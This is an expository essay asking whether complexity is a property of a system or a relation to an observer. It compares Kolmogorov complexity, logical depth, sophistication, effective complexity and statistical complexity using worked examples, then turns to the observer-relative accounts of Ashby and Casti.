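# Is Complexity a Property of a System or a Relation to Whoever Must Understand It?

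## What are people disagreeing about when they define complexity?

People call something complex when it has many interacting parts, or when it is hard to describe, predict or understand. The word is common in everyday speech and most of the sciences, but its users have never agreed on one definition. A mechanical watch and a glass of water show why. The watch is more complex for someone who has to repair them, because a hundred or more small parts must fit together in one particular way. If the task is to describe every molecule, the water is more complex, because a glass holds nearly 10²⁵ molecules in constant motion, while the watch contains fewer atoms, most of them in the regular lattices of its metal. For someone predicting what each will do when it falls off a table, the answer depends on how detailed the prediction must be. Both will reach the floor at about the same moment, but nobody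 can calculate where every drop of water will end up.

The ranking changes between these jobs even though the watch and the water stay the same. Perhaps complexity depends on who is dealing with a thing and why, or perhaps each object has several fixed properties, all of which people call complexity.

The word "complexity" comes from the Latin *plexus*, interwoven, so a complex thing is one that is difficult to separate (*Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, 2013). According to Stephen Wolfram's historical note in *A New Kind of Science*, the idea of complexity as a coherent scientific concept became popular only in the late 1980s. Earlier writers mostly used the word to describe the system itself, meaning that it had large numbers of components with extensive connections, though some, especially in social science, defined complexity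 relative to people, as whatever goes beyond what human minds can handle.

Later work added more definitions. In 1999 the journal *Science* ran a special issue on complex systems. The philosopher James Ladyman and colleagues pointed out that its survey articles each used different properties to characterize complexity, including feedback, spontaneous order, the lack of central control and a large number of parts. *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, also describes this disagreement and concludes that there is still no agreed universal measure of complexity.

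### Four things that share the name

Some people who call a thing complex are talking about features of the object, such as its parts and the connections among them. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (Standish, 2008) examines the obvious ways of counting these. Counting parts ranks a car above a bicycle, which seems right, but it ranks a pile of sand above both. Counting only distinct parts solves the problem with sand but fails on writing, since a shopping list and a Shakespeare play use the same 26 letters. Counting connections also fails, because a network in which everything is linked to everything is no more complex than one with no links. All of these methods also require someone to decide first what a part is.

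Others define complexity as the length of a description. By this measure a sand pile is simple, because "sand, so many grains" is nearly all there is to say about it, whereas a car needs a book of blueprints. But the length depends on what the description may leave out, and the sand pile's is short because it omits the position of each grain.

The length of a thing's description also differs from the work needed to predict or change it. Standish compares an almanac of tide tables with Newton's laws applied to the Earth, Moon and Sun. The two contain the same information, and the laws take far less paper, but a sailor who wants to know when the tide turns is better off with the almanac, because looking up the time is much faster than calculating it by hand from the laws. Similarly, a shop's program that stores a tax rate in one place may be about as long as one that repeats it in forty places,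 but updating the rate takes a single edit in the first program and a search for every copy in the second.

Finally, complexity can mean the feeling of difficulty. This feeling varies between people and with what they have learned. The inside of a watch baffles a novice but looks routine to a watchmaker. The feeling is also an unreliable guide to how much work it takes to understand something, since people can feel familiar with a mechanism and still predict its behaviour wrongly.

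### A kind or an amount

Another confusion arises because people use "complex" in two ways. Sometimes it names a kind of system, one that includes ecosystems and organisms but not pendulums or levers. It can also describe an amount, as when someone says a human is more complex than a nematode worm. The second use puts everything on one scale and implies no boundary between complex and simple.

Dominique Chu's *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity* (2008) shows that the definitions differ in more than phrasing. Measures based on information give every object some score, however low. Other researchers call a jumbo jet merely complicated and a bacterium complex. They reason from a method used in physics and engineering, which starts with an ideal case and then corrects for real conditions. For example, the law that all bodies fall at the same speed holds in a vacuum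 but not in an ordinary room, where a bound journal lands before a sheet of paper, so engineers can start from the law and correct for the air. People can design a jet this way, module by module. They call a system complex when the method stops giving useful results, so a system that the method can handle has no complexity at all, whatever its information content.

Chu describes two further notions that fit with neither. For the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, a system is complex if no finite formalism can model all of its aspects. Computer programs are by definition not complex in this sense, although they are among the easiest things to score with an information measure. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who wrote about science in public decisions, locate complexity in the interactions between a system and its surroundings. Nuclear fission, for example, became complex in their sense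 when it began to affect the world outside the laboratory. Chu concludes that such notions are fundamentally incompatible and that refining them would not make it possible to merge them.

### Some terms from computing

Much of the argument concerns artifacts, meaning things that people have made or trained, and many of the examples and the units of measurement come from computing. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, learning that something of probability *p* has happened gives −log₂ *p* bits, so a fair coin toss gives one bit and an outcome with a one-in-eight chance gives three. People also call a single 0 or 1 in a computer's memory a bit, and they measure a file's length by counting these.

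A *program* is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. Programmers usually write these instructions as *source code*, text in a programming language that other people can read and that other software translates into the machine's own form. Two pieces of source code can make a computer do exactly the same thing even though only one has helpful names and a clear layout.

A *neural network* is a different sort of program, because most of its behaviour comes from numbers that nobody wrote. These numbers, the *weights*, set how strongly the network's artificial neurons influence one another. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as "a specific configuration of billions of these weight values". A *large language model*, the type behind most chatbots, is a neural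 network that produces text by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from patterns in a large body of training text. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), compiled for Congress by the USCC, a US government commission, gives "un", "believe" and "able" as the possible tokens of one longer word. The code that runs such a model can be fairly short, but someone who has read all of it still knows little about what the model will write.

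### Four positions

The *intrinsic view* is that complexity can be defined from the object alone, as mass can. People may differ in how hard they find a program, but on this view that difference is a fact about them. Its proponents hope for a general quantity like temperature, which sums up the motions of countless molecules in one number. Candidates include several formal measures from information theory.

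According to the *relational view*, complexity has a fixed value only for a given object, observer and task. The observer is whoever or whatever has to describe, predict or check the object, and has particular knowledge, purposes and resources. In *Complexity measures for complex systems and complex objects*, Pablo Funes calls complexity "a relationship between a system and an interested observer". W. Ross Ashby and John Casti also developed this idea.

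Pluralists think that "complexity" names several properties and that no single number can measure them all. In *Measuring complexity*, Wiesner and Ladyman (2019) list five conditions for complexity, such as feedback and a large number of interactions, and eight possible products, such as self-organisation and memory. They argue that any one measure captures only an aspect of this collection, but they do give a yes-or-no test for whether a system is complex. It must meet all five conditions and show at least one of the products.

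Chu proposes that researchers keep "complexity" as an informal word, stop trying to measure it, and instead measure well-understood proxies, such as the number of functional parts in an organism or how deeply its structures nest inside one another. This work might eventually lead to an agreed definition, or it might not.

These positions overlap in practice, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann is hard to assign to any one of them. He and Lloyd wrote that it would take a great many concepts to capture everything people mean by complexity, which is the pluralist's point. But they also said that the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities comes closest to ordinary usage. In *Plectics*, published by Edge, Gell-Mann wrote that every quantity called complexity depends on context. His *Simplicity and Complexity* (2001) illustrates this with neckties. A hand-painted tie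 has a more complex pattern than a plainer one if one ignores the soup stains, but a dry cleaner may care about the stains rather than the pattern.

### Chu's two tests

Chu reached the proposal by asking what a scientific measure of complexity would require, and set two tests. First, the measure needs a well-defined procedure, meaning that a competent observer can tell whether someone has carried out a given measurement correctly. Temperature passes this test because observers know that a thermometer must come into equilibrium with the thing it measures, so a quick touch does not count. Second, the measure needs conceptual soundness, meaning that the procedure must measure what the concept describes, and the concept must capture what complexity "really is", which for Chu may be either an essence or a consensus among researchers. A well-defined procedure is not enough on its own, since anyone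 can compute *Q*²*T*^½ precisely from heat *Q* and temperature *T* without learning anything from the result.

Many measures already have trouble with the procedure. One is the length of the shortest algorithm that generates a thing. For a computer file, one can at least search for short programs and so find an upper limit. For an organism, it is unclear what the algorithm would be. One researcher might compress a description of the animal and another its genome, and they would get different answers with no way of choosing between them. Chu examines Christoph Adami's "physical complexity", which estimates how much information organisms carry about their environment from how similar the genomes in a population have become. Adami used it successfully on Avida, a population of evolving computer programs. But the measure can't be applied to things without genomes, such as a jumbo jet, and if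 a bacterium and an Avida program both reached the maximum score, it would be unclear whether they were equally complex.

Chu regards soundness as the deeper problem. Biologists broadly agree on which things are alive, so they can reject a definition of life that misclassifies a clear case. No such list of known cases exists for complexity. People will agree that a cat is more complex than a screwdriver, but they soon disagree about other comparisons. In *Complexity Measures* (1999, updated 2025), Cosma Shalizi asks whether humans are clearly more complex than whales, termites, or even termite mounds. Chu argues that a further criterion could not settle the matter, because it would already have to contain the true notion of complexity, and checking it would require another criterion, and so on without end.

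The last step proves less than it seems to, because the same regress threatens every concept, including life. Prior agreement about examples stops the regress for life, so the argument rests on the factual claim that researchers have no such agreement about complexity. That claim has held up well for the word in general. Shalizi complains that a new measure appears every few months and that hardly any of them connects to another variable, so they play no part in a theory of when or how things become complex. The claim is less secure for a narrower purpose. Standish observes that two people who divide up and interpret a system in the same way can agree on its complexity, and engineers working on one kind of product with a single task may well be in that position.

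### What approval and maintenance depend on

People who must approve a system need a formal definition of "complex" because rules attach duties to the word. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice to makers of large aeroplanes, counts a system as complex when its operation or failures are "difficult to comprehend without the aid of analytical methods". This defines complexity relative to an observer but leaves open who the observer is.

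For custom chips, the same agency starts with the chip itself. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) tells manufacturers to consider factors such as the number and simplicity of a chip's functions and interfaces, its independent clocks and its internal states. A simple chip needs much less documentation than a complex one, but a device made entirely of simple components may still be complex. A companion document, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022), considers a chip with complex functions that an automated tool has verified exhaustively. Under the older industry standard, the manufacturer could in theory call this chip simple. The FAA still classifies it as complex, because the classification depends on the chip's design and not on how it was checked.

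Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, instead classifies hardware as simple or complex by how feasible and how difficult it is to verify adequately. On that wording, a better verification tool could make a chip simple without any change to the chip. The FAA counts features such as functions and clocks, but it does so because they affect whether tests and analyses can cover everything the device might do, so its criteria also reflect a concern with what a checker can verify. An FAA-sponsored study of avionics sought a more exact measure that would help predict when a system is too complex for the agency to assure its safety.

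How complexity is defined affects how software maintainers can reduce it. If it is a property of the program alone, they have to change the program, and a tool can score every revision and reject those that raise the score. If it also depends on the observer, training and good documentation reduce it too, and a program can become more complex without any change to its code when the only engineer who knew it leaves.

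## Can complexity be measured from the object alone?

To measure complexity from the object alone, theorists usually start by writing the object down as a string of 0s and 1s. As with Chu's example of the organism and its genome, someone may first have to choose what to write down, and Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, leaves it to the philosophy of science to determine whether this can be done robustly. If we take the string as given, we can compare the measures on three examples: 1,000 zeros, the results of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the first 1,000 binary digits of π. To most people the zeros look simple and the other two look equally disorderly, since the digits of π pass the usual statistical tests for randomness. But a short program can calculate the digits of π, while almost certainly no short program can produce the coin tosses.

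### The shortest program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proposed measuring a string by the shortest program that produces it. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x on a computer U is

K_U(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop.

U has to be a *universal computer*, one that can imitate any other computer given suitable instructions. A program such as "print 0, 1,000 times" is enough for the zeros. A longer run of zeros needs the same program with a bigger number in it, and writing a number n takes about log₂ n bits, or ten bits for 1,000. In general, as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explain, a long string that a short program can compute has a complexity of roughly the logarithm of its length. This includes the digits of π. Their program is longer because it contains a method of calculation, but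 only the number of digits to print has to change for a longer string.

A counting argument shows that the coin tosses are unlikely to have a much shorter program. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

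Suppose that on some computer U the scores are 50 bits for the zeros, 400 for π and 1,020 for the coin tosses. These figures are invented but plausible in size. The tosses take slightly more than 1,000 bits because the program also has to mark where it ends.

### Changing the computer

The scores depend on U, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

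|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses a program that makes U imitate V. Putting this program in front of any program for V gives a combined program that runs on U and prints the same string, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the imitating program. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and neither imitating program depends on x. For Bédard, this makes Kolmogorov complexity, in a sense, a "universal and absolute quantity of information".

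Whether c is small enough to ignore depends on the strings. Let c be 300 bits, and let V be a computer with a built-in command for π but an awkward way of repeating things. On V, π might score 100 and the zeros 200, the reverse of their order on U. The coin tosses still score highest, because they score at least 720 on V and π scores at most 700. In general, two strings are sure to keep their order only if their scores on U differ by more than 2c.

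In practice the constant is a serious problem. According to *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), it is always large enough to produce very different values, and the effect is worst for strings shorter than the code that implements the machine. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given sequence there is some machine on which it has the lowest possible complexity. For example, an engineer could build a computer that outputs these particular coin tosses when given a one-bit program.

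The usual answer, that the constant stops mattering as strings grow, works for comparing the coin tosses with π or the zeros, but not for comparing π with the zeros. At a million digits, the coin tosses score about a million bits, π about 410 and the zeros about 60, and no ordinary choice of computer will close the gap between the coin tosses and the other two. But the scores of π and the zeros grow together with the logarithm of the length, so they stay about 350 bits apart, and a constant of 300 can always reverse their order. *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings* notes that most research concerns long, nearly random strings, for which the constant is negligible.

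Theorists could remove the problem by agreeing on one natural computer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls finding one an outstanding problem of the field. It also shows that choosing a computer is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, and that it may be easier to argue that an encoding is natural. Other researchers run many small machines, count how often they output each string, and treat the frequent strings as simple. Some models of computation give partly similar rankings under this method. However, *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) acknowledges that the constant remains, and that researchers still have to choose the type of machine and how long to wait for machines that may never finish.

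### Why nobody can calculate it

Even once the choice of computer is settled, no program can calculate K for every string. Suppose a program of 5,000 bits could. A programmer could then build it into a program of perhaps 6,000 bits that goes through all strings in order, calculates K for each, and prints the first one with K above a million. The shortest program for that string would have to be longer than a million bits, but the 6,000-bit program prints it, which is a contradiction.

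Trying out every short program doesn't determine K, because some run forever and no general method can identify which. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes running them all in parallel and keeping the shortest one that has printed the string so far. This yields better and better upper limits on K, but nobody can tell in general when the limit has reached the true value. In any fixed system of axioms, there is also a number L such that no proof can show that a particular string has a complexity above L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reports that on typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits. With an L that small, nobody could prove that a particular sequence of a million coin tosses has a complexity near a million bits, although nearly all such sequences do.

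This is compatible with the intrinsic view, since a string has a definite complexity on a given computer whether or not anyone can find it, just as a beach has a definite number of grains of sand. But people can only estimate that complexity, usually with file-compression software, and the estimate depends on which software they use. A common compressor looks for repeated passages and finds none in the digits of π, so it would give them the same score as the coin tosses.

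A more damaging objection is that K is highest for noise. A page of random letters scores above a page of a novel, and the coin tosses score above everything else of their length. Shalizi concludes in *Complexity Measures* that K measures randomness, not how complicated something is. Standish avoids this result by adding an observer who treats random strings as interchangeable, but a defender of the intrinsic view needs a solution that depends only on the string.

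### What someone already knows

The theory can account for an observer's knowledge through *conditional complexity*, K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer is also given the string y. Here y can stand for whatever someone already knows. If y is a program for π, the complexity of π drops from 400 bits to about 50. If y is a record of the coin tosses, their complexity drops from 1,020 bits to the few needed for "copy y". The complexity of the zeros hardly changes, because it was already low.

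Conditional complexity also gives a rule for adding up descriptions, which Bédard states as K(x, y) ≈ K(x) + K(y|x\*), where x\* is the shortest program for x. Describing two things together takes about as many bits as describing the first, plus whatever is new in the second. The saving, K(y) − K(y|x\*), measures the information they share. It is about the same in both directions, so a manual shortens the description of a machine by about as many bits as the machine shortens the description of the manual.

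Choosing the computer used to define K means deciding what knowledge to take for granted. A computer with a π program built in gives strings roughly the same scores that U gives them when y is that program. A defender of the intrinsic view can still say that K(x|y) merely relates two objects, but plain K, the case in which y is empty, isn't quite neutral.

### Running time

One repair is to measure how long the short program runs. When Kolmogorov introduced his measure, he remarked that some objects with very short programs might take an unrealistically long time to compute. In the late 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett based a measure on this idea. The *logical depth* of a string is the shortest running time among the programs that print it and are at most s bits longer than the shortest one. Without the allowance s, the depth would depend only on the shortest program, even if another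 program just two bits longer ran a thousand times faster.

The zeros are shallow because their program only prints one symbol repeatedly. The coin tosses are shallow too, since their shortest program contains the whole string and copies it out. π is the deepest of the three because only its digits must be calculated, though an ordinary computer can do this in well under a second.

Gell-Mann's *Simplicity and Complexity* gives another example, the energy levels of atomic nuclei, which seemed to require extremely complex laws when he was a graduate student. Physicists now think the levels follow from simple theories, chiefly quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, but the calculations were still too elaborate for the computers of 2001. Although a short set of laws determines the levels, they have great depth because calculating them from those laws takes so much work. Standish's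 almanac of tides saves the sailor this kind of work.

This repair removes noise from the top of the ranking, but it adds another choice. Running times vary with the computer by more than an additive constant, because one machine may need many steps to simulate a single step of another. The result also depends on the size of s. A program that stores the 1,000 digits of π is about 620 bits longer than the one that calculates them. If s is larger than 620, the stored version is short enough to count, and the digits of π are as shallow as the coin tosses.

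### Separating structure from noise

The other repair splits a description into two parts and counts only the part that describes structure. The first part names a set S of strings that contains x, which takes K(S) bits. The second gives the position of x within S, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The *sophistication* of x is

Soph_c(x) = the smallest K(S) among sets containing x for which K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c.

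The condition means that the two-part description can be at most c bits longer than the shortest possible description. Suppose a string alternates 500 of the zeros with 500 of the coin tosses. A good set for it is "all strings of length 1,000 with a zero in every other place". Naming this set takes perhaps 60 bits, which are structure, and picking out the string takes another 500, which are noise. For the pure coin tosses, the set of all 1,000-bit strings is good enough, so nearly the entire description is noise. For the zeros, the set can contain just the one string, since that string is simple to describe.

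Under this definition, π can have fewer than 400 bits of structure, even though its program is 400 bits long. Consider the set of all 1,000-bit strings that programs of at most 400 bits can print within a billion steps. This set has a short description that doesn't refer to π, and specifying π's position in it takes at most about 400 bits. If c leaves room for describing the set, most of the program for π counts as noise.

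*Effective complexity*, which Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed, works similarly but uses a probability distribution instead of a set. Ay, Müller and Szkoła give the most careful version in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008). They treat a distribution E as a theory of how x came about. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the theory's probabilities, and the entropy H(E) is the average amount of information still needed to specify an outcome. A good theory must make x a typical outcome, and K(E) + H(E) must exceed K(x) by no more than an allowance Δ. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among good theories.

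Ay and colleagues proved that incompressible strings of length n have an effective complexity of only about log₂ n, so noise no longer ranks as the most complex. They also proved that at every length some strings have an effective complexity close to n. But any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must take an astronomically long time to compute from a short description. The digits of π are quick to compute, so their effective complexity can't exceed that threshold.

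No one can prove that a particular string is highly sophisticated, because the limit on proofs about K also applies to sophistication. One way around this is to cap the computing time available for finding structure, but that introduces a bounded observer. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) explains that even approximating sophistication requires searching for the best model and the best way to specify the string given that model.

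Depth and sophistication are nevertheless closely related. The *busy beaver function* gives the longest running time of any program of a given length that eventually stops. Bédard explains that when this function is used to convert running time into program length, logical depth and sophistication are the same quantity. This supports the intrinsic view, since definitions with quite different starting points would be unlikely to agree if each were only a matter of taste. Bédard also found that the two measures differ when both are calculated given extra information y, by an amount that depends on what y reveals about which programs stop.

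### Which regularities count

The allowances c and Δ strongly affect the result. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that sophistication is unstable when the allowance changes by a constant. In Ay and colleagues' version, every string becomes effectively simple once Δ is large enough. With the invented scores, this happens for π when Δ is about 610 bits plus a constant, after which "any string of length 1,000" is an acceptable theory of it.

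Someone also has to decide which models are allowed. If the allowed models include a universal one that can imitate all the others, the structure can always be moved into the second part of the description, as *Meaningful Information* proves. *Algorithmic Statistics* reports that in one such class, the structural part therefore has a complexity of about zero for every string. Excluding universal models is a fairly principled solution. Among the remaining classes, finite sets and computable probability distributions give essentially the same sophistication. Three different rules for picking the best model also carry the same information, up to logarithmic terms.

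In *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2003), the philosopher James McAllister raised the more basic objection that the effective complexity of a data set depends on the practical and intellectual interests of whoever studies it. For example, one researcher with a century of temperature readings may count the yearly cycle as a regularity and the daily ups and downs as noise, while another may be interested in both. For a string with no physical meaning, McAllister thinks the effective complexity is close to zero, equal to the Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the extra rule someone uses to pick out the regular part.

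Ay and colleagues build this dependence into their definition of effective complexity. They imagine a scientist who wants a theory of the present state of the universe and thinks it important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This scientist accepts only theories that make such a value likely. Someone who considers the value an accident accepts more theories and will tend to find a lower effective complexity for the same universe, because adding requirements can raise effective complexity but never lower it.

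Defenders of effective complexity reply that a context can determine which regularities matter, and that each object then has a single value. They add that this value gives information about both the object and the context of the investigation.

McAllister's claim about meaningless strings is too strong. Once someone has fixed the computer and the allowances, the formal definition gives one value without any judgment about what is interesting. For real data, though, accepting the reply means accepting most of the objection, because the relational view predicts a quantity that has one value for each pair of object and context.

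### Memory for prediction

*Statistical complexity* avoids universal computers altogether. Peter Grassberger proposed the idea in 1986, and James Crutchfield and Karl Young later gave it this name. It applies to a process that keeps producing symbols, and it measures how much someone must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. If the process spends a fraction pᵢ of its time in causal state i, its statistical complexity is

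C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A source of endless zeros has one causal state, because every history leads to the same prediction. A fair coin also has one, because past tosses don't help predict the next. Both therefore have a complexity of zero, so neither disorder nor repetition alone raises the score any longer. The process that alternates zeros with coin tosses has two equally common states, one in which the next symbol must be zero and one in which it is a toss, so it needs one bit of memory.

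The number π is harder to score because it is one fixed sequence, not a process with probabilities. An analyst who estimates probabilities from the digits will find that they look like flips of a fair coin and score π at zero. An analyst who knows the digits come from π can predict every one, but only by keeping track of the position, and the standard definition assumes the probabilities stay the same over time.

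| Measure | 1,000 zeros | 1,000 coin tosses | 1,000 digits of π | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | 50 bits | 1,020 bits | 400 bits | The computer |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Higher, but still modest | The computer and the allowance s |
| Sophistication and effective complexity | Low | Low | At most about 400 bits, and low with a generous allowance | The computer, the allowances, the permitted models and any regularities that must count |
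| Statistical complexity | 0 | 0 | 0 if the digits pass for random data, otherwise undefined | The symbols and the process behind the data |

Statistical complexity also depends on what kind of memory stores the past. In *The Ambiguity of Simplicity*, Aghamohammadi, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2016) studied a standard model of magnetism, a long row of atoms that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. The best prediction of the next atom in the row depends only on the one before it, so there are two causal states. As the temperature rises, the atoms become nearly random and the two states give nearly the same prediction. Ordinary memory must still record which state the process is in, and the complexity rises towards one bit. Quantum memory can store the two states in an overlapping form, which takes less room as their predictions become more alike, so the complexity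 measured with quantum memory falls above a certain temperature.

The hotter of two rows can therefore be more complex by the classical measure and simpler by the quantum one. Aghamohammadi and colleagues found this reversal in most of the pairs of temperatures they compared. They also showed that for some pairs, no improvement in quantum models could make the two measures agree. *Error-tolerant witnessing of divergences in classical and quantum statistical complexity* (2017) reports a later experiment that observed the reversal in a quantum simulation of such a row. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) extends the result to agents that respond to inputs. The order of some strategies reverses, but the order of others never does when the inputs are independent of one another.

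The two kinds of memory follow from physics, so a defender of the intrinsic view can say that each process has two objective complexities. But which process is more complex then depends on which kind of memory the predictor has, and this is a fact about the observer.

### The best case for an intrinsic measure

James Ladyman, James Lambert and Karoline Wiesner reviewed many of these measures in *What Is a Complex System?* (2013) and argued that statistical complexity best captures the kind of order that complex systems produce. Its advantages over other measures are that it is zero for both uniform and purely random processes, and that a process's probabilities alone determine its causal states. Researchers can also estimate it from data, which is true of few other complexity measures. Shalizi, who is sceptical of most complexity measures, has worked with colleagues on the causal states of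 rat neurons.

This is a good argument for statistical complexity as a measure of memory, but a process can need a lot of memory without being complex. A signal that is always 0 except for a 1 at every millionth place is easy to understand. Yet a predictor has to count its way to each 1, so the process has a million causal states and a statistical complexity of about 20 bits, far more than the alternating process. Researchers must also decide what counts as a symbol. For example, someone who records a neuron has to choose how finely to divide time, and different divisions can give different states. By 2019 Wiesner and Ladyman had themselves become pluralists about how to measure complexity.

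Some results about Kolmogorov complexity hold for every universal computer, and they offer firmer support. An infinite sequence is random if, for some constant, the first N symbols always have a complexity of at least N minus that constant. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* point out that the size of the constant depends on the computer but its existence does not. On every universal computer, an endless series of coin tosses is random in this sense with probability one, while endless zeros and the full expansion of π are not random. The average complexity per symbol also approaches the same value on every computer, one bit for the coin tosses and zero for the other two. These properties depend on the sequence alone, but they only separate the random from the computable, so they put π in the same class as the zeros.

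Lower bounds on computation support the intrinsic view in another way, because they apply to everyone who attempts a task. Suppose someone has to sort 1,000 cards and can learn their order only by comparing two at a time. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. There are 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible orders, so some require at least 8,530 comparisons. A clerk, a computer and an AI system all face this limit. Similarly, anyone who must be certain that an unknown string of 1,000 digits is all zeros has to check every digit, because any unchecked digit could be a 1.

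Such a bound does not depend on who is solving the problem. But it applies to a task with stated rules and many possible inputs, and it assumes that the solver doesn't already have the answer. Someone who wrote down the order of the cards before the shuffle can sort them without comparing any two.

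## What does it mean to call complexity a relation between a system and an observer?

To a neurophysiologist, a brain is a tangle of fibres and enzymes that would take a very long time to describe. A butcher only has to tell a sheep's brain apart from about thirty other kinds of meat. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, made this comparison in *Some Peculiarities of Complex Systems* (1973). He measured complexity by the amount of information that someone needs to describe a system. Picking out one of thirty equally likely items takes

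log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits,

so for the butcher the brain has a complexity of about five bits.

Ashby's other example was a bicycle. Most people would call it simple, but if it is the only clue to a crime, it may hold many significant details. An eight-digit serial number alone takes about 27 bits to record, more than five times what the butcher needs for the brain. *On System Complexity* (Casti, 1985) quotes Ashby's conclusion that a system's complexity is "purely relative to a given observer". Ashby rejected every attempt to measure intrinsic complexity.

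In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby distinguished a thing from a system. A pendulum has a length, a position, a temperature, an electrical conductivity and bacteria on its surface, and nobody studies all of these at once. An investigator picks the variables that matter for some purpose, and Ashby called that list of variables the system.

A defender of the intrinsic view could accept much of this. Once someone has fixed the list and the possible values, the amount of information is fixed too, and a clever butcher needs the same five bits as a dull one. Ashby's measure depends on what the observer has to tell apart, but not on how well the observer can do it. Ability does matter in his earlier book, where he calls a system "very large" if it is too rich for an observer with particular resources and techniques to handle.

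### Counting descriptions

The mathematician John Casti formalized the idea by defining the complexity of a system S for an observer O as the number of non-equivalent descriptions of S that O can generate. The observer starts with one description and varies some part of it to produce a family of descriptions. The observer then sorts these into classes, putting two descriptions in the same class if relabelling the inputs and outputs turns one into the other. The number of classes is the complexity.

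Casti's example is the ballpoint pen he wrote the manuscript with. It was simple to him because he could do only one thing with it. A chemical engineer could also analyse the plastic, the ink and the design of the ball at the tip, so they would find the same pen far more complex.

Casti also works out a mathematical case, which is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a machine has two inputs, u and v, and two meters that show

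y₁ = au + v
y₂ = u + v,

where a is the setting of a dial. The numbers in front of u and v form the matrix [[a, 1], [1, 1]]. Its *rank* is the number of meters that give independent information. When a = 1, both meters show u + v, so the second adds nothing and the rank is 1. At any other setting an observer can work out both inputs from the two meters, so the rank is 2. By a standard result about matrices, two settings are equivalent in Casti's sense exactly when they have the same rank. The dial has infinitely many settings, but they fall into two classes, and the complexity is 2.

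If the second meter is rewired to show u alone, the matrix becomes [[a, 1], [1, 0]]. Its rank is 2 at every setting, because the second meter gives u, and v can then be worked out from the first. All the settings are equivalent, so the complexity is 1.

The two machines can also be one machine seen by different observers. Suppose the machine has a second dial, b, so that the second meter shows u + bv. If b is stuck at 0, an observer who can turn only the first dial gets a complexity of 1. An observer who can turn both dials will find settings, such as a = 2 and b = ½, at which one meter repeats the other in different units, and will get a complexity of 2.

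The definition is precise, but in this example it is too coarse to capture most of what makes a large machine hard to follow. Turning a single dial of this kind changes the rank by at most one, so the complexity can only be 1 or 2, even for a machine with a thousand inputs and a thousand meters.

Ashby and Casti both describe cases in which the person who knows more finds the object more complex. The watch was the opposite case, since its insides baffle a novice but look routine to a watchmaker. Both can happen because knowledge lets people notice more differences and do more things with an object, which adds descriptions, but also makes any one job easier. A chemical engineer who only wants to write a letter will find the pen as simple as Casti did. Comparing observers therefore tells us little unless they have the same task. W. Phillips and S. Thorson, whom Casti quotes, concluded in 1975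 that no description of a system's complexity is adequate unless it specifies both the class of observers and their purposes.

### Matching the system and its controller

A pendulum does not react to the person watching it, but a public reacts to its government. Casti therefore counts complexity in both directions. *Design complexity* is the complexity of the system for its observer, and *control complexity* is the complexity of the observer for the system. He contends that a system becomes uncontrollable when these are too far apart, and offers a "golden rule" for managers:

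design complexity = control complexity.

Casti thinks that in most Western countries, citizens and government find each other complex. Citizens see an unwieldy bureaucracy that does incomprehensible things, while officials see a fickle public made up of interest groups, where any favour to one group has side effects on the others.

A manager can follow the rule by simplifying the system or by becoming more capable. Casti warns against always simplifying the system. He could bring a Chopin sonata down to his own level by having the pianist play only the white keys, but this would destroy the variety that makes it interesting, so he would do better to improve his listening.

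Casti's rule resembles Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. But Ashby's law sets only a minimum for the controller, while Casti's rule requires the two numbers to be equal. Casti gives no evidence that systems fail when the numbers differ, and no method for counting the non-equivalent descriptions of a government. His rule is at best a reminder that training the operators can be an alternative to simplifying the machine.

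### The language of description

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon remarked that how complex a structure is depends critically on how we describe it. His example was a square of 64 letters that looks jumbled but consists of four small blocks of letters, arranged in larger blocks that also repeat. Someone who names each block can write down the whole square with 35 symbols.

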